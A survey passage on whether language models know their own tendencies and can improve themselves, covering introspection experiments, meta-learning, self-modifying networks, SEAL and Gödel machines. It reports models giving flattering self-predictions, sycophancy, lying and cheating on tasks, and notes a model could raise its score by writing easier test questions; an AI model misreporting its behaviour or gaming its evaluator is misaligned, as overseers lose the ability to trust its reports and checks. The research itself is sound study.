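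In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied behaviour that matters more in practice, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They used nine evaluations and nine underlying models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured how often each model behaved in a given way under various conditions, then correlated those rates with several kinds of prediction. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means they don't track it at all.

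| What the predictor sees | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking the model about itself was the worst option in both rows. The frontier models were better than the smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying their own tendencies. The one clear effect of naming the model as the subject was to make its predictions more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way to a user's objections on any topic.

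In some of these evaluations, models had almost nothing specific to themselves to know, because they all found the same questions hard. The fairest test is where models differ most, as they did in two evaluations of whether agents break the policies they work under. When models could see the test questions, their answers about themselves correlated with the results at 0.11 and 0.22, while their answers about agents in general correlated close to zero. But other models' answers about themselves did equally well, at 0.24 and 0.21, so these correlations are not good evidence of self-knowledge. The models also saw only the opening of each task, which is a poor basis for forecasting a long interaction.

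*Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) is more favourable. It reports, based on its own benchmark, that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways, but that this ability does not readily carry over between models or tasks. The results are easier to reconcile if a model can predict a short answer by partly computing it, but cannot do the same to predict how often it would lie across a hundred different situations.

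### Describing habits acquired in training

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can sometimes describe habits that nobody has described to them. They fine-tuned models on examples that showed a particular behaviour, such as choosing risky options or writing insecure code, without naming it. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models produced statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

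Self-application needs this kind of knowledge, but the knowledge may have a simple source. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a minimal add-on to a model's weights. Adding one fixed vector to the activations reproduced nearly all of the trained behaviour. If that vector represents something like "risk", it could push the model towards both risky choices and the word "risky" without the model examining its choices. They also found that the self-descriptions were specific to each domain, with separate representations for different tasks. A model that correctly describes one of its habits may therefore be wrong about another.

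### Noticing a planted concept

Knowledge of a present internal state is harder to test, because the researcher needs to know what the state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gets around this by creating the state. He records a model's activations when it reads about some concept and subtracts its average activations for other words, which leaves a vector $v$ for the concept. While the model works on something else, he adds this vector to the activations $h$ at one layer of the network:

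$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model has read that a researcher may inject "thoughts", and it has to say whether it detects one and what it is about.

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. This dependence must be internal to the network, so a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier output does not qualify. This might exclude an example that Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept as minimal introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, in which a model correctly infers its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, so just outputting the injected word is not enough. Lindsey has only indirect evidence on whether models meet this last requirement.

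Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model said that the ocean remained calm while denying that it had detected anything.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers, again with no false alarms, but it named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. Three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". The model seems to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Even the detection is partly a tendency to say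 yes to strange questions. At one of the better settings, the injected model claimed in 29% of its answers to feel as though it had hands.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether the models were detecting an internal change at all. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials as well. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen's usual answer was that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregular input could explain the earlier successes. They add that a crude rule could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size.

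A model's network can also contain information about its own state that its answers don't reflect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters usually answered "no" whether or not a concept had been injected, but its intermediate layers carried a signal that distinguished the two cases. With better prompts, its answers reflected much of this signal.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) avoided the bias towards "yes" by altering the activations for one of nine sentences and asking the model which one. It compared the answers of OLMo 3 32B with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model was at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training, the model reached 89.6%. That is far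 better than the results for naming concepts, but the alteration was also very easy to find, since the probe scored 37% even on a network with random, untrained weights. When the alteration was at layer 6 instead of the first layer, the trained model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

An alarm like this might be useful to a system trying to improve itself, but the system would still need another way to find out what was wrong.

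### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's internal state that it can talk about. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, from which the network reads off its next word:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

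The average covers a thousand prompts, positions $t$ in the text, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward. For each word in the vocabulary, this yields a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some point. The J-space is the set of states made up of a few such patterns.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, describes experiments in which researchers edited these patterns. They asked Claude to think silently of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered, and when they replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", it answered "rugby". Another prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the unspoken "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. So in these cases the model's report depended on the same representation that its reasoning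 used.

The J-space holds at most a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its contents, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning. Processing outside the J-space is harder for the model to report. When the researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped its patterns for Spanish and French, it named the language as French but still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the text. Similarly, people use grammar correctly without being able to say how.

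Anthropic also reports that the model correctly named many concepts injected into its J-space, which seems to conflict with the earlier "apple" results. However, the lens selects patterns because they make the model likely to say a certain word, so the injected pattern may directly cause the model to say it, which Lindsey's last condition was meant to exclude. The swaps are better evidence because they change answers that need a further step, such as counting an ant's legs. The lens is approximate, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit into a single token, the unit of text a model processes. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though it has released the code and a demonstration on open models.

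### Does self-knowledge help a model improve itself?

Liu and van der Schaar argue that to improve itself, an agent has to assess its abilities and ways of learning, plan what to learn next and how, and evaluate how the learning went so that it learns better next time. For example, a sycophantic model would detect that it changes its answers to law questions when users object, plan to practise against simulated objections, and afterwards check whether practice had worked better than studying more law.

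The plan can be no better than the assessment it starts from, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that a model cannot get a good assessment by asking itself, though it can get a better one from records of its behaviour. When they showed models their own measured behaviour under other conditions, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.19. But a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records, so the models had no advantage in interpreting records of their own behaviour.

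*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes an agent whose self-model takes its capability estimates from benchmarks and its history from protected logs. The language model may summarise these records but cannot write the authoritative entries. The paper is a company's proposal and reports no experiments, but this rule seems sensible because models tend to overrate their own abilities.

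A record of a system's behaviour goes out of date whenever the system changes itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on its own behavioural record improved some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave. Introspection could have an advantage here, because a model that predicts by simulating itself needs no retraining to update its predictions, at least for one-word answers. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on another model's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, without any further training in self-prediction.

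Few studies have directly measured the benefit. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite studies in which language models failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often made it worse. The studies are from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may well do better. The studies also test whether a model can judge an answer, which is a different skill from knowing its own tendencies. The clearest success is a robot built by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson in 2006, which continuously inferred a model of its own body and used it to recover after damage.

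More recently, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations even without the interruption, and mostly reverted when they removed the new representations from its J-space. This suggests that changing what a model would say about its conduct can change the conduct, whereas Betley and colleagues found that changing a model's conduct can change what it says about it. But people chose the principles, and the model did not have to discover any fault in itself.

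A better experiment would give one self-improving agent an accurate profile of its own weaknesses and an otherwise identical agent a different model's profile, then compare how much each improved. None of these studies does that, so the claim that self-knowledge helps self-improvement still rests mostly on argument.

### What current models can report

Models can reliably repeat general facts about language models, and they can often name something they were just holding in mind, such as a sport. Under favourable conditions, some can also detect that their activations have changed, or identify where. Their statements about how often they would misbehave are unreliable, as are most of their guesses about what a researcher has planted.

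Language models also have trouble explaining how they do things. Lindsey notes that a model able to do a calculation can still misdescribe the internal mechanism it uses. This is the most serious gap for self-application, because a system can't make a targeted repair without identifying what produces the fault. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call the present abilities "quasi-introspection" because they find no evidence that any model has complete access to itself. Complete access is a very demanding standard, and a model could fall well short of it and still make useful diagnoses. For now, though, a model's test records are a better source for diagnosis than its own account.

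## Learning rules that rewrite themselves

Much of a learning rule consists of numbers, such as how big a step to take after each mistake. A program can tune these numbers by trial and error without a description of what they do. Whether the process that does the tuning can also change depends on where its designers put it.

### Meta-learning and its fixed outer loop

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

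$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the error on some examples and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Meta-learning puts an outer loop around this procedure and adjusts some part of it so that it works better across many tasks. For example, a well-known method called MAML adjusts the starting weights $\theta_0$:

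$$\theta_0 \leftarrow \theta_0 - \gamma \nabla_{\theta_0} \sum_i L_i\big(\theta_0 - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta_0)\big)$$

If the tasks are board games, the outer loop measures how well the program plays each game after a little practice. It then adjusts the starting weights so that the same amount of practice helps more.

An outer loop can tune the learning rule as well as the starting point. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who in 1991 added adjustable parameters to the rule for changing a network's connections. Another approach trains a network with memory on many tasks until its memory can do the learning while its weights stay fixed.

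In all these methods, people write the outer loop, and it never changes. A third loop could tune it, but that loop would also be fixed unless a fourth tuned it, and so on.

Kazuki Irie, Imanol Schlag and colleagues encountered this regress in their work on fast weight programmers, in which a slow network changes the weights of a fast network with every new input. The slow network's own weights stay fixed after training. They tried adding another programmer to change the slow weights, but this only moved the fixed weights up a level. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022), they instead merged all the levels into one matrix.

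### One matrix that updates itself

The idea dates from 1993, when Schmidhuber proposed a network with special units for reading and changing its own weights. Each weight had a binary address. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so each address would need 20 bits.

The 2022 version can change every weight at once. At each step $t$, the matrix $W_{t-1}$ receives an input $x_t$, and four equations determine what happens:

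$$y_t,\ k_t,\ q_t,\ \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

- $y_t$ is the ordinary output, such as a prediction.
- $k_t$, the key, selects which of the matrix's responses to change.
- $q_t$, the query, selects the response to copy from.
- $\beta_t$ sets the learning rate for this step.
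- $\bar v_t$ is the matrix's present response to the key, and $v_t$ is its response to the query, which serves as the target.
- $\phi$ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- $\otimes$, the outer product, multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another, which gives a grid the same shape as $W$.

The last equation moves the matrix's response to the key part of the way towards its response to the query. The update changes every row of the matrix, including the rows that produce the output and those that produce the key, the query and the learning rate.

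A matrix with two inputs and one output has two columns and six rows, with one row for $y$, two each for $k$ and $q$, and one for $\beta$. If the two inputs are equal, then $\phi(x) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$ and each row produces the average of its two entries.

| Row | Weights before | Result | Weights after | Result for the same input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 1.8, 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5, 0.1 | 0.8 |
| $k$, first entry | 1.5, 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.35, 0.65 | 1.0 |
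| $k$, second entry | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| $q$, first entry | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| $q$, second entry | 0.7, 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.85, 1.55 | 1.2 |
| $\beta$ | 0.8, −0.8 | 0 | 0.5, −0.9 | −0.2 |

The key is $(1.1,\ 0)$, which $\phi$ turns into about $(0.75,\ 0.25)$, and the query becomes $(0.25,\ 0.75)$. In the top row, the response to the key is $1.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 1.4$, and the response to the query is 0.6. The difference is −0.8, which the learning rate of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ reduces to −0.4. Multiplying by the key then changes the row's two weights by −0.3 and −0.1. The other rows change in the same way.

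If the same input comes in again, the output is 0.8 instead of 1.0. The learning rate is now $\sigma(-0.2)$, about 0.45, and the key and query have shifted too, so the matrix will make a different change than it did the first time.

The four equations never change, so in the notation for Turing's puzzle they belong to $F$, and all of $W$ belongs to the changeable part $r$. The matrix controls which responses it changes and by how much, but every change is an outer product.

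### What the self-modifying matrix gained

Irie and colleagues compared their matrix with DeltaNet, a fast weight programmer. DeltaNet adapts during each task, but its slow weights are fixed, so it cannot change how it adapts. Both systems learned to classify images into five classes after seeing one or five labelled examples of each class. The images were either handwritten characters (Omniglot) or photographs (Mini-ImageNet), which are harder to classify. Both systems also learned to play six video games.

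| Test | DeltaNet | Self-modifying matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, one example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Photographs, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Photographs, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Photographs, after a sudden switch from characters | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Six games, new levels (normalised score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

The self-modifying matrix gave no benefit on a single task, but it did better when the task changed partway through, which is where the ability to change how it adapts should help. It also scored higher on the games, but by less than the standard deviation of either system's scores.

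Two other comparisons from the games show more clearly that changing the weights and keeping the changes for a whole game helped. The score on new levels was 15.3 with self-modification switched off and 16.1 when the researchers discarded the weight changes at regular intervals during play. However, DeltaNet got most of the same benefit. The learning rates the matrix set for itself varied only between 0.50 and 0.65, although the method allows anything from 0 to 1.

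Gradient descent found the initial matrix $W_0$, which the game-playing system needed 300 million steps of play to learn. At the end of every game, the system discarded its self-made changes and went back to $W_0$. All the self-modifications in these experiments were therefore what Schaul calls transient, meaning that they did not carry over between episodes. Only gradient descent, the fixed outer loop, made lasting improvements to the way the matrix changes itself.

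### Keeping only the changes that pay

A learner that keeps its changes for life needs some way to recognise the bad ones. In the 1990s Schmidhuber's group developed the success-story algorithm for this purpose. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) applied it to learners that face a sequence of tasks and collect rewards throughout their lives.

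In one version, the learner chooses its next instruction according to a set of probabilities. Some instructions act on the world and others change the probabilities, including those that govern future changes. An earlier report, *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, therefore makes no explicit distinction between learning and meta-learning. The first changes are mostly random, and the algorithm is designed to undo the ones that don't help.

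Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_n$ be the times of the changes that have survived so far. From time to time, the algorithm checks whether

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_n)}{t-v_n}$$

Each fraction is the reward per unit of time since a particular change, except the first, which is the rate over the learner's whole life. If the rates do not rise from left to right, the algorithm undoes the most recent surviving change and checks again. It stops when the rates rise in order or no changes remain.

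Suppose the learner has collected 50 units of reward by time 100. It changed itself at time 40, when its total was 10, and at time 80, when its total was 38.

| Period | Reward | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Since the change at time 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Since the change at time 80 | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |

The algorithm undoes the later change because the rate since that change is lower than the rate since the earlier one. It keeps the earlier change because the rate since then, 0.67, is higher than the lifetime rate of 0.50.

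A simpler test that compared each change only with the lifetime rate would have kept both. But the learner earned 28 units between times 40 and 80, a rate of 0.7 per step, and after the second change the rate fell to 0.6. The lifetime rate doesn't show this drop because it includes the slow early period.

The algorithm can also reward a change whose only effect is to improve later changes. The change at time 40 gets credit for all the reward since then, including reward from later improvements it made possible. Time spent on self-modification counts too, so a learner that keeps modifying itself has to gain enough reward to justify that time.

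The algorithm's weakness is that it credits a change with whatever happens after it. If the draughts program rewrites its credit rule just before a run of weak opponents, the new rule will look good even if it is useless. Likewise, the algorithm may discard a good rule if strong opponents follow. It repeats the test, so a lucky change can fail later. But it undoes changes in reverse order, so it cannot remove a bad early change without removing all the later ones.

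The learner can influence when the test takes place but does not change the test itself. Schaul points out that a learner can use feedback to correct its behaviour but not to correct the feedback.

### Why a network that changes everything must reuse its parts

In both approaches, humans design part of the learning process. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) asked how much of this human design a network could do without. They considered networks that can change all their own variables, including their weights.

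Such a network has many more weights than outputs. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights but produces only 100 numbers at each step, so it has to use each number many times to change every weight. The outer product does this efficiently, since two lists of 100 numbers give $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ products. In the small matrix above, a list of six numbers and a list of two determined all 12 changes.

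The point holds for any network that updates all its variables, as long as the variables influence one another. Suppose there are three variables, and the new value of the first depends on the old values of the first and second. That leaves only one unused old value for computing the other two new values, so at least one old value must be used twice.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber show that a network with fixed weights can do anything a network that rewrites its own weights can do, provided the fixed network is large enough and has a memory. The fixed network can store the other network's weights in its memory. At each step it computes the other network's output and weight changes, then writes the new weights back to memory, so the two behave identically from the outside. Conversely, a self-changing network can imitate a fixed one by leaving some of its variables unchanged.

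This is the neural-network version of the earlier objection that a fixed procedure can match any self-changing learner. It means the self-modifying matrix has no advantage in principle over an ordinary network with a large enough memory, provided gradient descent sets the starting values of both. One design may still be easier to train.

### More computation for better performers

The equivalence matters less if no outside procedure sets the starting values. A network with fixed weights would then keep the random weights it began with. Kirsch and Schmidhuber mention that some random weights might be good enough, but did not pursue this. A network that can change all its weights can at least move away from bad starting weights.

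Their method, fitness monotonic execution, starts from a random self-modifying network and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a network from the collection, favouring those with a higher average reward.
2. Run it on the task for a while, during which it changes its own weights.
3. Add the changed network to the collection.

The network generates all changes to its own weights, without gradient descent. Suppose two networks play equally well, but one tends to make harmful changes to itself and the other tends to make helpful ones. The helpful changes will produce better versions that run often and continue to change themselves, while the harmful changes will produce versions that perform badly and rarely run again. The method therefore selects for good self-modification as well as good play. It can also run many versions in parallel, unlike the success-story algorithm, which follows one learner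 through a single history.

The experiments were very small. In one, the method had to choose between a lever that always gave a reward of 1 and a lever that always gave 0. It found the right lever after about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, as fast as hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result. On a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing and learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that it had become better at improving itself, since the random noise in hill climbing never gets better at finding improvements.

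In a third test, the two levers swapped at random times. The network learned to switch levers if its inputs included its reward, but failed to adapt otherwise.

Hill climbing is a weak baseline, and standard methods solve the pole-balancing task easily, so these results show only that the idea can work. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also leave open whether the method really avoids using an outer optimiser. People still wrote the rule that gives better networks more running time and chose how strongly it favours them.

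### Language models that change as they read

A standard language model is a transformer whose weights stop changing when training ends. It can still use its current text, but only through those fixed weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) presents Hope, a model in which parts of the network keep learning as it reads. The paper treats a model and its training procedure as a set of learning processes nested inside one another, each running at its own speed.

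Half of Hope develops the idea of the self-referential matrix. It has several memories, most of them small networks of their own. As the model reads each token, one memory stores content, two others produce a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and two more produce a learning rate $\eta_t$ and a retention rate $\alpha_t$. Each memory $M$ then updates itself by

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) - \eta_t \nabla L(M_{t-1};\, k_t, \hat v_t)$$

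where $I$ leaves its input unchanged. The first term keeps a share $\alpha_t$ of the old memory and weakens what it held for this key. The second is a step of gradient descent that makes the memory respond to the key with the target $\hat v_t$. Each memory computes its own target from $v_t$, so the memory that sets the learning rate also determines what it will learn next.

The 2022 matrix is slow to train because it changes after every input, so each step can't start until the one before has finished. Hope divides the text into chunks and calculates all the updates for a chunk from the state at the end of the previous one, so a computer can do much of the work in parallel. Behrouz and colleagues trained versions with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is far smaller than leading models but much larger than the networks in the earlier experiments.

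The largest version averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans, an earlier Google design that also updates a memory as it reads, and 53.4% for a transformer. It also scored 100% on simple problems that require tracking a changing state, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The 2022 matrix solves these problems too, but a transformer scored 46% on one set of those strings and 0% on the other.

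The best evidence for self-modification comes from removing parts of it. When the researchers kept the component that produces keys fixed after training, average accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.9%. When they did the same for values, it fell to 55.1%. These losses are modest, but they suggest that changing the parts of the learning rule helps.

Transformers remained much better at finding exact details. On a test of retrieving one of several labelled items hidden in a 16,000-token text, the transformer scored 61.4% and Hope 14.8%. A transformer can look back at every token, whereas Hope has to compress the text into memories of limited size.

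The other half of Hope is a chain of blocks that update at different speeds, so that slow blocks can retain what fast ones lose. This part produced the paper's most striking results on learning one thing after another. In one, a model that studied Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, could still translate from both almost as well as a model that had studied only one. But those experiments replaced the self-modifying memories with ordinary attention, the transformer's way of looking back over its text. The results therefore support updating at several speeds but are not evidence for learning rules that change themselves.

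Hope still depends on an outer loop, in which ordinary training across many texts sets the starting state of every memory, much as gradient descent finds $W_0$ for the 2022 matrix. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, because a network of limited size has to forget something to make room.

Self-changing updates can also be unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying half of Hope to images, reports that the unrestricted update creates a "stability barrier", so it restricts the step size, one of the settings the model was supposed to control itself.

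### Models that write their own training data

Ren and colleagues argue that earlier self-improving systems struggled because they searched through huge numbers of possible changes to weights or low-level code. Language models can describe a change in words, which makes useful changes easier to find. SEAL, a system from MIT, uses this ability to let a model write its own lessons, which *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls self-edits. A self-edit contains training examples and sometimes settings, such as the learning rate.

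SEAL learns to write self-edits in an outer loop:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several possible self-edits, such as lists of facts that follow from it.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning on each self-edit produces an updated copy of the model.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the self-edits that led to the best answers, which makes it more likely to write similar ones in future.

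The researchers tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after training on one passage or on 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
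| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the notes helped a great deal more than training on the passage alone, which made little difference. After two rounds of the outer loop, the small model's notes helped it at least as much as notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The outer loop rewarded notes for single passages, so the gain on 200 passages suggests that the skill carries over to larger sets. Part of the improvement may come simply from more detailed notes, since asking for longer ones also raised the scores.

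In a second experiment, an even smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, for instance by rotating the examples or raising the learning rate. Its choices led to the right answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before the outer loop. The researchers used eight puzzles that they had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

SEAL lets a model change only part of its learning process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the code around the model. In practice, both studies limit self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure applies. The outer loop is also fixed and uses the updated copies of the model only to score the self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues add that one model could write the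 edits for another, so the method does not require a model to edit itself.

The changes a model makes to itself with SEAL do not yet reliably last. When a model learned a series of passages, applying a new self-edit for each, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. The experiment did not test whether the model also became worse at writing self-edits, which could have happened because that skill is stored in the same weights.

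The outer loop also takes a lot of compute. Scoring one self-edit requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage would take about four to six hours if the computer scored them one at a time.

Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which most text does not have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself while the passage is still in its context. That would bring back the problem of an editable evaluator, since the model could raise its score by writing easier questions.

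## Proving that a change to oneself is an improvement

A learner that judges its changes by later rewards may keep a useless change because it happened to face weak opponents afterwards. It also discovers that a change is harmful only after the harm is done. It could avoid both problems by proving that a change is an improvement before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving system based on this idea. The system can rewrite any part of its own software, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will be an improvement. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed self-referential mathematical statements in 1931.

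### How a Gödel machine works

The initial program has two parts, which share the computer's time. A solver deals with the environment, and it can be any existing learner, such as the draughts program. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the whole program, including itself.

The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers put into the program. These describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory;
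- the exact contents of the memory at the start, including the program;
- the environment, perhaps only as a member of some broad class of random processes;
- the rewards and the costs of each operation;
- the utility function, which defines what the machine should maximise;
- ordinary mathematics, including arithmetic and probability.

For the draughts program, the axioms might include the rules of the game, the time each instruction takes and a reward of one point per win. The program must contain a description of itself, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own source code (a quine).

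A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time $T$:

$$u(s, Env) = E\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$. The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which write proofs line by line. Each line is an axiom, follows from earlier lines, or records what part of the memory contained at a certain time. Inputs from the environment can enter a proof in this last way.
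2. A proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite, a program called *switchprog*.
3. A checking routine tests whether the proof has arrived at the target theorem for that rewrite.
4. If it has, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher and the axioms.

The target theorem compares two futures that differ in a single bit $b$ at a time $t_1$:

$$u[s(t_1) \text{ with } b=1,\ Env(t_1)]\ >\ u[s(t_1) \text{ with } b=0,\ Env(t_1)]$$

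The machine switches to the rewrite if $b$ is 1 and otherwise keeps running its present program, which continues to search for other rewrites. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time, and the machine drops the rewrite if it misses that deadline.

The searcher gives more time to shorter proof techniques. With 50 possible instructions, a particular ten-instruction technique gets about one part in $10^{17}$ of the search time. If that technique needs one second to produce its proof, the search could take about three billion years. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can rewrite a slow searcher, unlike earlier theoretical systems, whose searchers were fixed. However, the original searcher still has to find the first useful proof.

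### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The proof is short because the target theorem already contains this comparison, since the value of continuing the search includes the value of everything the searcher would find later.

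Suppose the draughts program wins half its games and has 100,000 left to play. It finds a rewrite that would raise its win rate to 60% but delete the proof searcher. If it waits, the searcher will eventually find a rewrite that would raise its win rate to 70%.

| Games until the searcher finds the better rewrite | Wins if it switches now | Wins if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 69,800 |
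| 60,000 | 60,000 | 58,000 |

The machine should wait in the first case and switch in the second, so it does not always adopt the first improvement it finds. But "globally optimal" means only that, for this particular searcher, switching is better than waiting. A much better program might exist that the searcher would never reach.

The comparison can also be very hard to prove, because the machine has to establish some limit on what its own search might find later. Schmidhuber notes that the machine only needs to show which utility is higher, without calculating either one exactly.

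The proof guarantees a real improvement only if the axioms it relies on are true. Suppose the machine's axioms include the false claim that opponents move at random. It could then prove that setting crude traps wins more games, rewrite itself accordingly and lose to every competent player. Its axioms would be consistent but false, so consistency is not enough. The utility function must also match the goal of winning, since a machine rewarded for capturing pieces may provably improve by that measure while losing more games.

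Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show how to give their self-simulating program an evaluator that accepts only proofs of the target theorem. The program then makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine and has the same guarantee, which depends on the axioms in the same way.

### Attempts to build one

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) considered how to build a Gödel machine. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink about his progress. Steunebrink had written Sleight, a system in which running programs can inspect and change their own code and variables. Sleight divides their operation into tiny blocks, so a program has about 50 million chances per second to stop and examine itself on an ordinary desktop computer. A program can easily cripple itself in Sleight, but it cannot crash the underlying system.

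Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on a description of how Sleight runs programs, in a form that a program inside Sleight could use in its proofs. He also expected difficulties with existing theorem provers, which are usually designed to reason about things that don't change. In a Gödel machine, the prover has to reason about a system that includes itself as it runs. As a hedge, Steunebrink was also working on AERA, Thórisson's seed-based architecture.

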